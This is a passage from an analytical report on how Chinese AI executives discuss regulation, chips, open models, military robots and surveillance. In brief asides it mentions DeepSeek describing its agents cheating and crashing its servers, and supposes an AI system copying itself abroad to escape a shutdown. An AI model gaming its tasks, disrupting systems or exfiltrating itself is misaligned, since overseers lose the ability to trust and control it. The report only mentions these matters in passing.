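Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, offered a simpler explanation that September. He told a conference in the United States that nobody in China talks about an AI apocalypse and that the Chinese story about AI is much more practical. ifeng's article put his remarks beside Xu's. Huang was wrong to say "nobody", because Zeng Yi had spoken of human extinction in July, and *People's Daily* had printed Zeng's case for going a little slower. The claim would be closer to the truth if Huang meant only executives. He also wants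 to sell chips to as many countries as possible, and had just told an audience that there was no real conflict between safety and speed.

### Chips, money, distrust and politics

A shortage of computing power could by itself explain Xu's answer. Huawei can't make enough chips to satisfy Chinese customers. Xu expected supply to meet demand worldwide in about 2029 and somewhat later in China, and large deliveries of the system he recommended for training models were not due until the end of 2026 or early 2027. Yet Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary, told the same session that six or seven Chinese laboratories would be trying to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years. The largest at the time had about five trillion. Companies that are short of chips are already going more slowly than they would like. The News International's *Does China agrees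 with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that some analysts regard the export controls as a pace limit that America has imposed on China alone. Those companies would see an agreement to slow down further as a second restriction on top of the export controls.

Huawei's commercial interest points the same way. More training means more demand for Ascend chips, and although Huawei was already selling everything it could make, it stood to gain in the long term. If Chinese developers train their next models on its systems, they will probably design later ones for them too. The model developers' interest is less obvious. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American research institute, told Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow the Americans' work on alignment and security. A follower gains if the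 leader slows down but loses if it must slow down too, so on this reasoning a Chinese founder should welcome Amodei's restraint without copying it. Saying so in public would be tactless, which may be one reason founders have stayed silent.

Distrust of American motives is the best-documented explanation, because Amodei himself supplied the evidence. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, and called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing wouldn't put at risk. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, saw more agreement between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, at least about the dangers. China can share the worry and still refuse the remedy if the person proposing it also wants China to lose. However, distrust explains Xu's conclusion better than it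 explains his tone, since a distrustful chairman could have accused the Americans of exaggerating and would have had the state press's support.

The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report, also attributes the scepticism to confidence in the state. On this view, if an AI system went out of control, Beijing could shut it down, black out the internet and detain the people responsible. Reuters describes a related official view that advanced AI is powerful but manageable, and reports that China was drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents. These views would help explain why officials are calm, but they explain less about executives, who would be the ones detained. A blackout in China also wouldn't reach a system that had copied itself to a server abroad.

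Political constraint is the hardest of these explanations to demonstrate. The foreign ministry had stated its position three days before Xu spoke, Huawei depends heavily on the government's goodwill, and a summit was a week away. Xu would have been reckless to endorse Amodei even if he privately agreed with him. But political constraint isn't needed to explain his answer, since a chairman who had chips to sell and resented the sanctions might have said the same thing in a country with a free press. Politics better explains why he talked only about markets when asked an open question about cooperation on AI, although trade was probably what he cared about most there too.

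Official language has shifted since then, with *Qiushi* publishing an article on an intelligence explosion in November. Executives who had been holding back only for political reasons can now propose much more safely that both countries slow down. If none does so over the coming months, that will be partial evidence that the chip shortage and the wish to catch up are more likely reasons than politics.

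## Disagreement with regulators: Jack Ma in 2020 and Tang Jie in 2026

Eric Xu risked little at home by disagreeing with Americans. Disagreeing with Chinese regulators is more dangerous. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, told an audience full of regulators that trying to avoid every risk was holding the economy back. In July 2026 Tang Jie of Zhipu wrote that openness, not barriers, makes AI secure. He wrote this four days after news broke that Beijing might impose a barrier of its own. Ma was clearly criticising the regulators, but it is still unclear whether Tang was criticising his government.

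### What Ma said at the Bund Summit

Ma spoke in Shanghai on 24 October at the Bund Summit, which brought China's bankers and financial regulators together for two days (Elegant and Chandler, *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech*, 2020). He called himself "basically retired", but he still controlled Ant Group, the payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba. Ant had set its share price the night before, and Ma told the audience that the listing was the largest ever priced anywhere.

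In the unofficial translation that accompanies the Chinese text in Interconnected's *Jack Ma Bund Finance Summit Speech*, Ma opens by saying he had been torn about whether to come and that his views might be immature, wrong or laughable. He then politely insults his audience of professionals by remarking that many professionals no longer talk about their own profession.

Ma first criticized the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. He compared them to a club for old people. He said they were designed for Europe's ageing and overcomplicated financial systems, whereas Chinese finance was young and hardly had a system at all. Applying the same rules to China, he said, would be like giving a child medicine for Alzheimer's disease. He concluded that China should worry less about systemic risk, the danger that one institution's failure brings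 down many others, and more about building a healthy financial system.

Preventing systemic risk is a large part of a financial regulator's job, so Ma was telling his listeners they were working on the wrong problem. Central Banking's *Jack Ma slams Basel regulations* reported the speech as an attack on Chinese regulation as well as Basel.

An obvious weakness in Ma's argument was that a young financial system can evidently produce serious trouble too. Thousands of peer-to-peer lending platforms, which matched savers with borrowers online, had appeared in China within a few years, and Ma admitted that the country had learned a big lesson from them. But he said they had never been real internet finance, because they lacked rich data, proper risk control and a credit system based on data. He blamed them largely on theories that people had thought up in offices.

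Ma then accused the banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lend against collateral and guarantees. He said that entrepreneurs who have pledged everything they own make bad decisions under the pressure, and that banks push loans on good companies that don't need them until some of those companies go bad. He acknowledged that collateral had once been an advanced idea and that China's forty years of growth had depended on it. But he wanted lenders to judge borrowers by their data instead, as Ant did.

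Ma's longest criticism was of regulators. He divided the Chinese word for regulation, *jianguan* (监管), into *jian*, watching over something as it develops, and *guan*, stepping in when there is a problem or when one can be foreseen. He said China was very good at *guan* but clearly short of *jian*. He complained that officials were managing an airport with methods meant for a railway station. In his view, rules that forbid things were mere "documents", while a real policy encourages development. He said China especially needed "policy experts" instead of "document experts". At Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, he had made anyone who wanted to add a rule remove three others.

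Some of what Ma said was ordinary business lobbying. A banker in many countries could have said something similar even to his remark that the answers on digital currencies should come from the market, not from regulators or research institutes. The Chinese financial press was still unimpressed. Two days later, Caixin's *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020) summarized his complaint as the industry hampering innovation in the name of preventing risks.

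### How a complaint became an attack on officials

Ma did not name any Chinese regulator or agency, but he made the speech personal by suggesting a motive. He said many regulators around the world had made their own departments free of risk while the whole economy and society became risky. This accused officials of protecting themselves at everyone else's expense, which went beyond calling a rule out of date. The words "around the world" did little to distance the accusation from Chinese officials, since some of China's top regulators were listening, according to The Asset, and Ma had just been talking about what "we" in China do badly.

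Ma also used Xi Jinping's words to criticize Xi's officials. He first quoted Xi's saying that "success does not have to come from me", which he took to mean accepting responsibility for the next generation. He later quoted Xi on improving the ability to govern, which he understood to mean healthy growth under orderly regulation, not regulation that leaves no growth. Executives who talk about AI usually quote Xi to show agreement with policy. Ma treated Xi's words as a standard that regulators were failing to meet, implying that he understood the president better than they did. Quoting Xi therefore gives executives much less protection when they do it to correct officials.

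The setting didn't help him either. Executives who want new or gentler rules can ask for them at the Two Sessions. Ma instead used what he called an "unofficial forum" to "speak freely", and he didn't ask any agency for a specific change. He described the whole global financial system as outdated and said that many people were able to reform it but unwilling to. He ended by saying that if green, sustainable and inclusive finance was a mistake, Ant would keep making it again and again. The Chinese wording (一错到底), which means persisting in an error to the very end, is stronger, and regulators could easily have heard it as a promise to ignore them.

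Days later, after a meeting with regulators, Ant announced that the share sale was suspended indefinitely. Ma largely withdrew from public view, but he gave a speech about AI during Wang's "five-year disappearance", in December 2024, which Chen (2024) covered in *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*.

The speech can't explain everything that happened to Ant. Regulators had reasons to examine a lender of that size even without it, and Elegant and Chandler's article ran under a headline about why Beijing was reining Ma in "again". Still, the sequence of events suggests a connection, and founders who watched it didn't need to know the exact cause to become more careful.

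### Tang's letter to his staff

Tang made his case in a less exposed setting, a letter to Zhipu's employees. He sent the letter, called "The Wave Has Arrived", on 11 July 2026, according to Forkast. Most of it concerned "Touch High", a two-year plan to put research on artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term revenue. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* lists the plan's four lines of research: long and complex tasks, agents that work as "digital employees", models that train themselves by playing against other models, and security constraints that grow along with a model's abilities.

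The Standard does not mention openness. Bloomberg, which had seen the letter, reported that part. According to Popa's summary of the Bloomberg report, Tang wrote that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and not be controlled by a select few, and that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. This is an English paraphrase of a letter to Chinese employees, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single word.

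Tang's reasoning is familiar from open-source software, where many users can inspect a program and report its flaws. It applies less well to open-weight models, which nobody can take back after release, as Zhipu acknowledges in its own risk framework. The letter's plan for stronger security constraints is also somewhat at odds with the argument, since users who have the weights can try to remove those constraints.

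The timing made the passage newsworthy. On 7 July, Reuters had reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models (Trivium China, *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models*, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce had led the discussions in June. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu itself took part (Knobloch, *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*). Two of Reuters' sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. Officials also discussed unreleased models and penalties for leaking or stealing the technology (Nusca, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, 2026).

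Tang must therefore have known about the proposal, unless Zhipu's representatives did not tell him. But in the published accounts of the letter, he does not mention the ministry, the talks or any Chinese restriction, and the only opponents he names are the "select few" who might control the technology. The suggestion of a conflict with Beijing comes from Popa, whose headline says that Tang's own government "may disagree".

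### Whose barriers Tang meant

Tang may have been thinking only of the United States. In June the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful Claude models from all foreign users. Within days Zhipu promised to make its new model, GLM-5.2, open-source with no restrictions on use. The company said that cutting-edge intelligence "should not belong to only a few" (Creative Collaboration, *Zhipu jumps as Wall Street bets on China's open AI*, 2026). Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48 percent on 15 June and closed about 33 percent higher.

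That was three weeks before Reuters reported the Chinese talks. Tang's letter repeats the idea in nearly the same terms, so he may simply have been reusing a message that investors had received very well. Zhipu also promised "technical access without borders" on the download page for GLM-5.2.

Tang's remarks on barriers and the select few would have been familiar to Chinese officials, who use similar language about the West. Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) collects examples from official documents, including an October 2025 article by a Chinese consul general in Russia. The consul general accused some Western countries of exploiting technological monopolies and building a "moat" around their technology, and called for openness and cooperation.

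The argument that the target was Chinese rests on the date and the audience. Zhipu's employees didn't much need an argument against American policy, but they had good reason to wonder whether the Chinese government would let them keep publishing their models. The US government can keep Claude and advanced chips from a Chinese company, but it can't easily stop the company from putting its own weights online, as the Chinese government can. A plea to keep frontier AI open, made to people who build open models in Beijing, can therefore naturally be read as directed at the Chinese government.

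On balance, the American reading better explains Tang's wording, because Zhipu was already using it in June, while the Chinese reading better explains why he might have thought it worth repeating in July. He could have meant both. The ambiguity protected him, because an official who objected would first have had to say that the barriers were China's, when the government had not announced any.

Tang's position also matched one official policy. Beijing had been promoting Chinese open models as a development tool for poorer countries, and the restrictions could undermine that pitch, according to Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models*. Trivium China thought Beijing wanted the kind of control Washington was exercising over dangerous tools such as Anthropic's Mythos. The government was thus weighing two conflicting aims, and Tang spoke in favor of one before it had chosen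 between them. Ma, by contrast, had attacked rules already in force and the people who enforced them.

On 17 July, six days after the letter, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that China remained committed to open-source AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of experts' comments on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China took this to mean that China wasn't ready to give up open source. But she also expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany could not tell whether the talk of restrictions came from worry about unsafe models or from fear of losing know-how to foreigners.

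Officials prepare a speech of that importance well in advance, and open source was already policy, so Xi's remarks are not evidence that Tang had persuaded anyone. The remarks do make it less likely that anyone would punish Tang for praising openness, and neither he nor Zhipu is known to have suffered for the letter. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 that autumn suggests that, if Tang was resisting restrictions in July, he wasn't demanding that every model be released at once.

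### What companies can say in a prospectus

Zhipu warned investors about the burden of AI regulation more frankly than its executives are known to have discussed those rules on stage. But Chinese regulators have also limited candour in listing documents. The China Securities Regulatory Commission's rules on overseas listings, which took effect in March 2023 and also apply to Hong Kong, bar the securities firms and law firms working on a listing from misrepresenting or disparaging China's laws and policies, business environment or courts. That July, Reuters reported that the commission had asked Chinese lawyers to tone down descriptions of China-related risks in prospectuses.

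A written rule about how a company's advisers may describe the law is firmer evidence of a limit than anything in the cases of Ma and Tang. But the rule covers only documents for a share sale and does not mention interviews or speeches. Still, the word "disparage" is open to wide interpretation, and a lawyer whose client needs the commission's clearance will probably avoid wording that might qualify.

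A bank or law firm that put Ma's sentence about risk-free departments into a prospectus would struggle to explain why it was not disparagement. Zhipu's warning about compliance costs is easier to defend, because investors could lose money if the company left it out.

### Deleted articles about AI policy

Critics may not be safe even if they leave officials and their motives out of it, though Ma's speech might suggest that they are. Censors deleted the articles about foreign AI tools and the "AI island", which, as Wang describes them, questioned a policy and its effects. Wang mentions no attack on any official in them.

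The evidence is limited because Wang covers all of these articles in one sentence and does not say who wrote them. The articles may have contained something more provocative that Wang left out. A request for foreign AI tools is also partly a complaint about the system that blocks foreign websites, which was a sensitive subject long before chatbots. The censors could have been protecting that system rather than AI policy.

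It is also hard to know how often this happens. China Digital Times, a site that documents Chinese censorship, keeps a public archive of deleted articles, named after the 404 error code. It added 31 articles in September 2026, mostly from the messaging app WeChat, and says the archive holds a small fraction of what disappears each day, according to the anoni.net community's *Deleted articles added to China Digital Times' 404 archive in September 2026* (2026). In November the site counted 39 deletions, bringing the archive to 2,785 articles. The main topics listed in *【404文库】中国数字时代2026年11月404文章统计* (2026) include a prison sentence for a man who had demanded unpaid wages and the suicide of an associate professor at Yan'an University, but not AI. That is mild evidence that AI policy was not among the censors' main concerns that month, though an archive this incomplete could easily miss a few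 dozen articles on the subject.

Tang wanted people everywhere to be able to use frontier models, which for Zhipu means foreigners using Chinese ones. The deleted articles argued that Chinese people should be able to use foreign models, which implies that domestic ones may not be good enough and that the state is wrong to keep foreign ones out. An executive who applied Tang's principle to imports would be repeating an argument that censors have removed. Chinese AI companies also benefit from not having to compete with American ones at home, so their executives would have little reason to make that argument even if it were safe.

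## Military AI: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Unitree

Chinese technology companies seldom bring up the military use of AI themselves. They discuss it mainly when an American official or a foreign journalist accuses them of helping the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and then they talk about their own conduct. Alibaba denied such an accusation and later went to court over a related one. DeepSeek gave no public answer, and Unitree said other people had armed its robots. None of them said whether the PLA's use of AI is dangerous.

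### Alibaba and the White House memo

In mid-November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of providing technical support for Chinese military "operations" against American targets. According to Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025), the memo said the company gave the Chinese government and the PLA access to customers' IP addresses, wifi information and payment records, as well as "different AI-related services". Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* noted that the Financial Times could not verify the claims.

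Alibaba called the allegations "complete nonsense" and "completely false". It described the leak as a malicious attempt to undermine Donald Trump's trade deal, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025). But about three weeks before Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the trade deal, the deputy defense secretary had written to Congress that Alibaba belonged on a list of companies that aid China's military, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025).

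The Chinese foreign ministry denied having asked Alibaba to help with unlawful data collection or storage (MLex's *China denies report alleging Alibaba aided military data collection* (2025)). That denial doesn't cover lawful requests, and Chinese law requires companies operating in China to give the government data when it asks. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said that Alibaba "has no choice" but to comply (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025)). The published denials don't address whether Alibaba could refuse. An executive who discussed this would have to describe the state's power over the company, which is a more sensitive subject in China than an American accusation.

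On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba on the list, and two weeks later the company sued. The Pentagon based its case partly on alleged ties to two Chinese government bodies, the commission that oversees state-owned companies and the industry ministry (Didi Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). Alibaba said it had no relationship with the commission and no military licence, and that every company in China, including American ones, must follow the ministry's rules. "A regulator is not an affiliate," it wrote in its petition. This answers the claim of affiliation well, but it doesn't settle what the PLA may have received from Alibaba. The company also argued that the Pentagon had violated its rights to due process and free speech, according to *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (Dang, 2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

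Alibaba was bolder in a statement to the state newspaper Global Times, saying it was not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026)). Military-civil fusion is President Xi's policy of using civilian innovation to strengthen the armed forces. Since a state newspaper printed the denial, companies can evidently distance themselves from the army when they are contradicting Washington, though Alibaba did not criticize the policy.

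### DeepSeek's silence

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models, so the company could not defend itself simply by saying that anyone can download them. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carries the Reuters report, also includes the claims that procurement records of the PLA and related bodies mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions.

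Reuters could not verify the procurement records. Even if the count is right, a record might mention DeepSeek only because a buyer wanted software built on its free model. The claim about services is more serious, but the official cited no contract or date.

Reuters reported that DeepSeek did not respond to the military allegation or to questions about privacy, its Nvidia chips and its alleged use of shell companies to get around export controls. Two Chinese ministries didn't comment either. DeepSeek therefore did not say whether it had army customers or would turn them away. Its silence is poor evidence of a special limit on discussing the military, because the company was equally silent about chips and its founder rarely speaks to the press.

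The accusation returned in January 2026, when Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). The military's use of the models doesn't show that DeepSeek arranged it. Still, DeepSeek has openly described how its agents cheat and crash its servers, and it could have been as open about who its customers are.

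### Unitree's pledge and the armed robot dogs

Unitree took a public position on weapons in 2022, after Russian media showed one of its robot dogs carrying a rocket launcher. Unitree replied that its products were only for civilian use and blamed resellers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*. In October it joined Boston Dynamics and four other robotics organisations in an open letter. They wrote, "We will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" (quoted in Michigan Tech, 2022), and promised not to help others do so.

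The letter is the closest any of these companies has come to warning about armed machines. But the danger it describes is "untrustworthy people" who might use robots to threaten others or invade their civil rights (Fortune, 2022), a description that need not include armies.

Chinese state television then showed armed Unitree robots with Chinese troops. In footage from May 2024, the robots took part in an exercise with Cambodia, and a soldier said they could replace humans in "reconnaissance and target strikes". In April 2025, the Chinese military released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot with a rifle on its back carries the logo of Unitree's Go2 model. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, describes both videos. Unitree has said it does not sell to the Chinese military. In August 2025, it also said it "has always been a civilian robotics company"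 and that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to War on the Rocks, a publication on military affairs.

This defence is plausible. Michael Martina of Reuters reported that US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree robot for an exercise in 2023, and nobody takes that as proof that Unitree arms the Marines. War on the Rocks argues that Unitree "isn't really lying", because the Communist Party brought the military to the company through channels that required no order, classified contract or consent.

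Universities could be one such channel. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022 that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Two months earlier, Unitree had promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". The documents suggest that Unitree could have reviewed this sale, though they don't show what it knew about it.

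Unitree has not said in its replies whether it has ever refused a customer on these grounds. It has not publicly asked the PLA to stop arming its robots, although the 2022 letter would have given it a reason to. It did not answer Kharon's questions about military exercises, agreements with the PLA or sales to universities.

In 2026 Unitree said even less. Its prospectus for a share sale in Shanghai does not mention military applications, Kharon found in a later investigation. In June the Pentagon listed Unitree as a contributor to China's defence industry, and in August the company did not respond to Reuters. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, had been more open in his 2016 master's thesis. Martina reported that Wang named "defense" there first among possible future applications of his work, ahead of security, family and education.

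### What secrecy rules forbid

Military AI is the topic where a written rule comes closest to limiting what executives themselves can say. Ten bodies, including the CAC and the military's political work department, issued measures on online military information that took effect on 1 March 2025. *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the measures prohibit information that denies or attacks China's defence policies and strategies. They also ban the release of secrets about how weapons are developed, produced, tested and deployed.

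In *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead*, Hope (2025) notes that Article 14 covers "unpublished information" as well as military and defence-industry secrets. That category could be very broad. If Unitree learned from a repair request that an infantry unit was using its robots, posting that might break the rule even if nobody had classified it. Austin Wang, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about the PLA's use of its robots, it could not disclose the details "without breaking the law".

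The same measures encourage people to publicise military modernisation. State television can therefore show an armed robot dog, while its manufacturer has to be careful about explaining how the army got it.

However, neither Jiang nor Hope describes a ban on discussing AI in warfare generally. Unitree still issued its denial five months after the measures took effect. The measures also cannot explain what companies left unsaid before 2025, though China already had a state secrets law, which it revised in 2024.

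The CAC has enforced the rules, but the known targets are not executives. It published cases in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. China Daily's *Top internet watchdog cracks whip on defamatory military-related posts* describes accounts that defamed the armed forces, others that sold footage of military operations, and veterans who appeared in uniform to solicit gifts from viewers.

Secrecy also makes the companies' statements hard to interpret. A company with a classified army contract could not confirm it, so outsiders learn little from a refusal to comment, and they can't easily check a denial.

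### The cost of an American listing

American policy gives companies a reason to keep quiet about military customers that would apply even without Chinese censorship. The Pentagon's list doesn't impose sanctions, but it limits government contracts and serves as a warning to American suppliers, according to Prothom Alo's *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants are aiding China's military*. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has generally been unable to sign contracts directly with companies on the list. The immediate effect was likely to be limited, given the kinds of companies involved, according to the law firm newsletter Cleary Trade Watch (2026).

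The damage to business relationships may be greater. Alibaba told the court that it was losing backers in the United States. Unitree gets about 20 percent of its supplies from abroad, and one of its main suppliers appears to provide Nvidia computing modules. Unitree also faces a separate American restriction on new robot models, which it warned investors about in July 2026 (Ma Tong, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, Global Times, 2026).

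DeepSeek's position in June 2025 was different because it was not on any American trade blacklist. Chinese companies could then legally rent advanced American chips in many foreign data centres unless they were blacklisted or the exporter knew that the chips were helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. Discussing an army contract would have put DeepSeek's access to such chips at risk. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals further.

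Tai Ming Cheung, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, told Kharon that the risk of foreign sanctions had for years helped limit cooperation between the PLA and private technology firms. An executive who boasted about military work would be giving the Pentagon evidence of it.

Fear of sanctions explains why companies don't admit to military ties, but not why they never criticise military AI, since criticism might help them in Washington. Unitree's claim to be a civilian company would have been much more convincing if the company had condemned the armed robots on state television. Domestic reasons explain that silence better. Officials could treat such a statement as an attack on defence policy, and Unitree depends on government support. State-affiliated funds have invested in it, and Xi invited Wang Xingxing to speak at a closed-door meeting with business leaders in February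 2025, which also suggests that the 2022 pledge had not harmed him. Wang may also have no objection to what the army is doing, or may not want to draw more attention to the videos.

### Human control of weapons in official speech

Chinese officials speak about military AI more freely than companies do. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The minister of state security lists warfare among AI's risks and cites examples from other countries.

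After Xi met Trump at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview, he also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. These promises differ, because an AI system that chose a single target in a small skirmish without human involvement would break the second but perhaps not the first.

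China's own record contains neither promise. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The article presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention weapons, armies or autonomous action in connection with AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke noted.

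Xinhua may have left out something the leaders agreed on, since such summaries are short and selective. Bessent may also have turned Xi's general phrase about human control into a specific commitment. Without a joint text it is impossible to tell, so the claim of a military agreement relies on the American account.

Thorbecke called the reported agreement the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. Even the promise Bessent described would permit much military use of AI. In March 2026 state television showed the "Robot Wolf", a four-legged combat machine from a subsidiary of a state-owned defence group. The broadcaster said the machine could "autonomously identify and aim at targets", leaving only the final decision to strike to a human.

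### How firm the limit is

No serving executive appears to have publicly criticised the Chinese military's use of AI, though an isolated remark in a Chinese interview could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. Such criticism is best classed as off-limits, but the evidence is uneven. A written rule forbids attacking defence policy online and disclosing unpublished military information, which is stronger evidence than most themes have. The known penalties fell on people who ran social media accounts. The only evidence that a founder could not give a broader warning, such as that the PLA is automating too quickly, is that executives avoid doing so.

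Opposing armed robots in general is a conditional theme. Unitree signed a letter doing so in 2022 and faced no known penalty, but this is a single case from before the 2025 measures, and the letter blamed untrustworthy individuals.

An executive could probably also repeat the principle that humans should control weapons, because Xi has endorsed it for nuclear arms. It would be much riskier to ask whether the Robot Wolf leaves its operator enough time to make a real decision. The answer depends on the weapon's performance, which the measures protect as secret, and an unfavourable answer could count as an attack on defence policy.

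## The state's own use of AI: surveillance and political control

Much of what the Chinese army does with AI is secret, but companies advertise the AI they sell to Chinese city governments. SenseTime's *2025 Sustainability Report* names Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen among the cities that use the company's platform for analysing camera images. SenseTime, which made its name in facial recognition, discusses this business freely. Suppliers say far less about the risk that the state might misuse what it buys.

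### Censors, cameras and their suppliers

In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Nathan Law, 2026) reports that posts about the exchange surged on Chinese social media until censors suppressed them. One WeChat user tried to send a colleague a joke about immortality, but it vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. A second user tried the phrase with the same result. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist, and the story comes from a post on X. It is also weak evidence about AI, because a simple list of banned words could have blocked the message.

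According to Law's general account, WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted AI tools because human reviewers could not keep up with more than a billion internet users. The software scans text, photos and video in real time, blocks some posts and flags others for human review. The software has a weakness that scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". When people are afraid to write something, the software has fewer examples to learn from, and those who still write it invent puns and homophones that the software hasn't seen. Posts from foreign platforms are only a partial substitute, because people there use different slang.

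Tencent's executives presumably know how often WeChat's filters fail. Describing the failures would be a technical disclosure, much like DeepSeek's account of its cheating agents, but it would also mean describing what the authorities want blocked.

Facial recognition is a more visible form of surveillance. In October 2019 the Beijing subway planned to use it to decide which passengers needed extra security checks, according to Sixth Tone's *Facial Recognition To Sort Beijing Subway Passengers for Screening* (2019). Passengers with high enough "passenger credit scores" would go through a faster lane.

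China's demand for surveillance equipment helped SenseTime and its rival Megvii grow quickly, according to BloombergQuint's *Alibaba-Backed Startup Tests Investors’ Appetite for AI Security in Hong Kong*. "Smart city" projects brought in more than 47 percent of SenseTime's revenue in the first half of 2021, The Standard's *Testing time for SenseTime IPO* reported. Megvii had 339 corporate clients in 112 Chinese cities in mid-2019. Smart-city projects usually include public security, Caixin Global (2019) noted, but they can also include traffic, water management and emergency response, so these figures don't show how much money came from the police.

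The US government put SenseTime's Beijing subsidiary on an export blacklist in October 2019. The New York Times had reported that SenseTime supplied facial recognition software to authorities who used it to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021). Washington also blacklisted Megvii over alleged involvement in abuses against Muslim minorities, and Megvii said it "strongly objects", Caixin Global (2019) reported.

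At least one accusation was wrong. Human Rights Watch reported that an app for mass surveillance in Xinjiang used Megvii's Face++ software, and later issued a correction. Megvii told investors that the report had done "significant damages to our reputation", according to Fortune (2019). A falsely accused company has an honest reason, as well as a commercial one, to be guarded about the subject.

### How the suppliers describe misuse

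Megvii published AI principles in July 2019, the month before it applied to sell shares in Hong Kong. The company promised that "we do not weaponize our technologies" and said that AI should not trample on human autonomy (Megvii, 2019). It did not say who might try to misuse its products. It also promised to obey applicable laws, but that promise offers little protection against a police programme that is legal.

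Megvii came closer to the subject in its share filing, where it acknowledged possible concern about the misuse of AI for mass surveillance "that could affect user perception, public opinions and their adoption", as quoted by BloombergQuint. Probably few Chinese suppliers have used "misuse" and "mass surveillance" in the same sentence. But the harm Megvii described in the filing was to demand for AI, and it mentioned the people under surveillance only as users who might lose confidence. Yin Qi, Megvii's co-founder and chief executive, wrote that the company sought solutions that "respect people's dignity and privacy", and added, "These are real policies, not mere words", according to Biometric Update.

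Megvii's policy was unusually specific. It required customers to promise not to use its technology for improper purposes, "including infringement of human rights", Quartz reported. The promise could bind a police force that bought directly from Megvii, but most of the company's smart-city customers were system integrators, firms that combine several suppliers' products for a government or company. AVCJ, a publication on Asian private equity, found that Megvii counted the integrator as its customer "instead of the relevant end-user". A police force that bought a finished system from an integrator might therefore never have made the promise.

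SenseTime responded to the American blacklisting by saying it was "deeply disappointed" and was developing a code of ethics, according to Fortune (2021). It had already sold its majority stake in a surveillance firm based in Xinjiang. In an August 2021 advertisement in the South China Morning Post, it warned of "abuse or misuse" and said it did not shy away from such challenges. The passages that Fortune (2021) quotes do not identify who might commit the abuse.

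Four months later, SenseTime had to be more precise for investors. *Risk Factors* (2021), a chapter of its Hong Kong prospectus, warned of misuse by "third parties for inappropriate purposes". The passage gives one example involving police, from Europe, and does not mention Chinese police. The European Parliament had recently called for a ban on police use of facial recognition in public places, and SenseTime worried that bad publicity might spread, although it did little business in the European Union.

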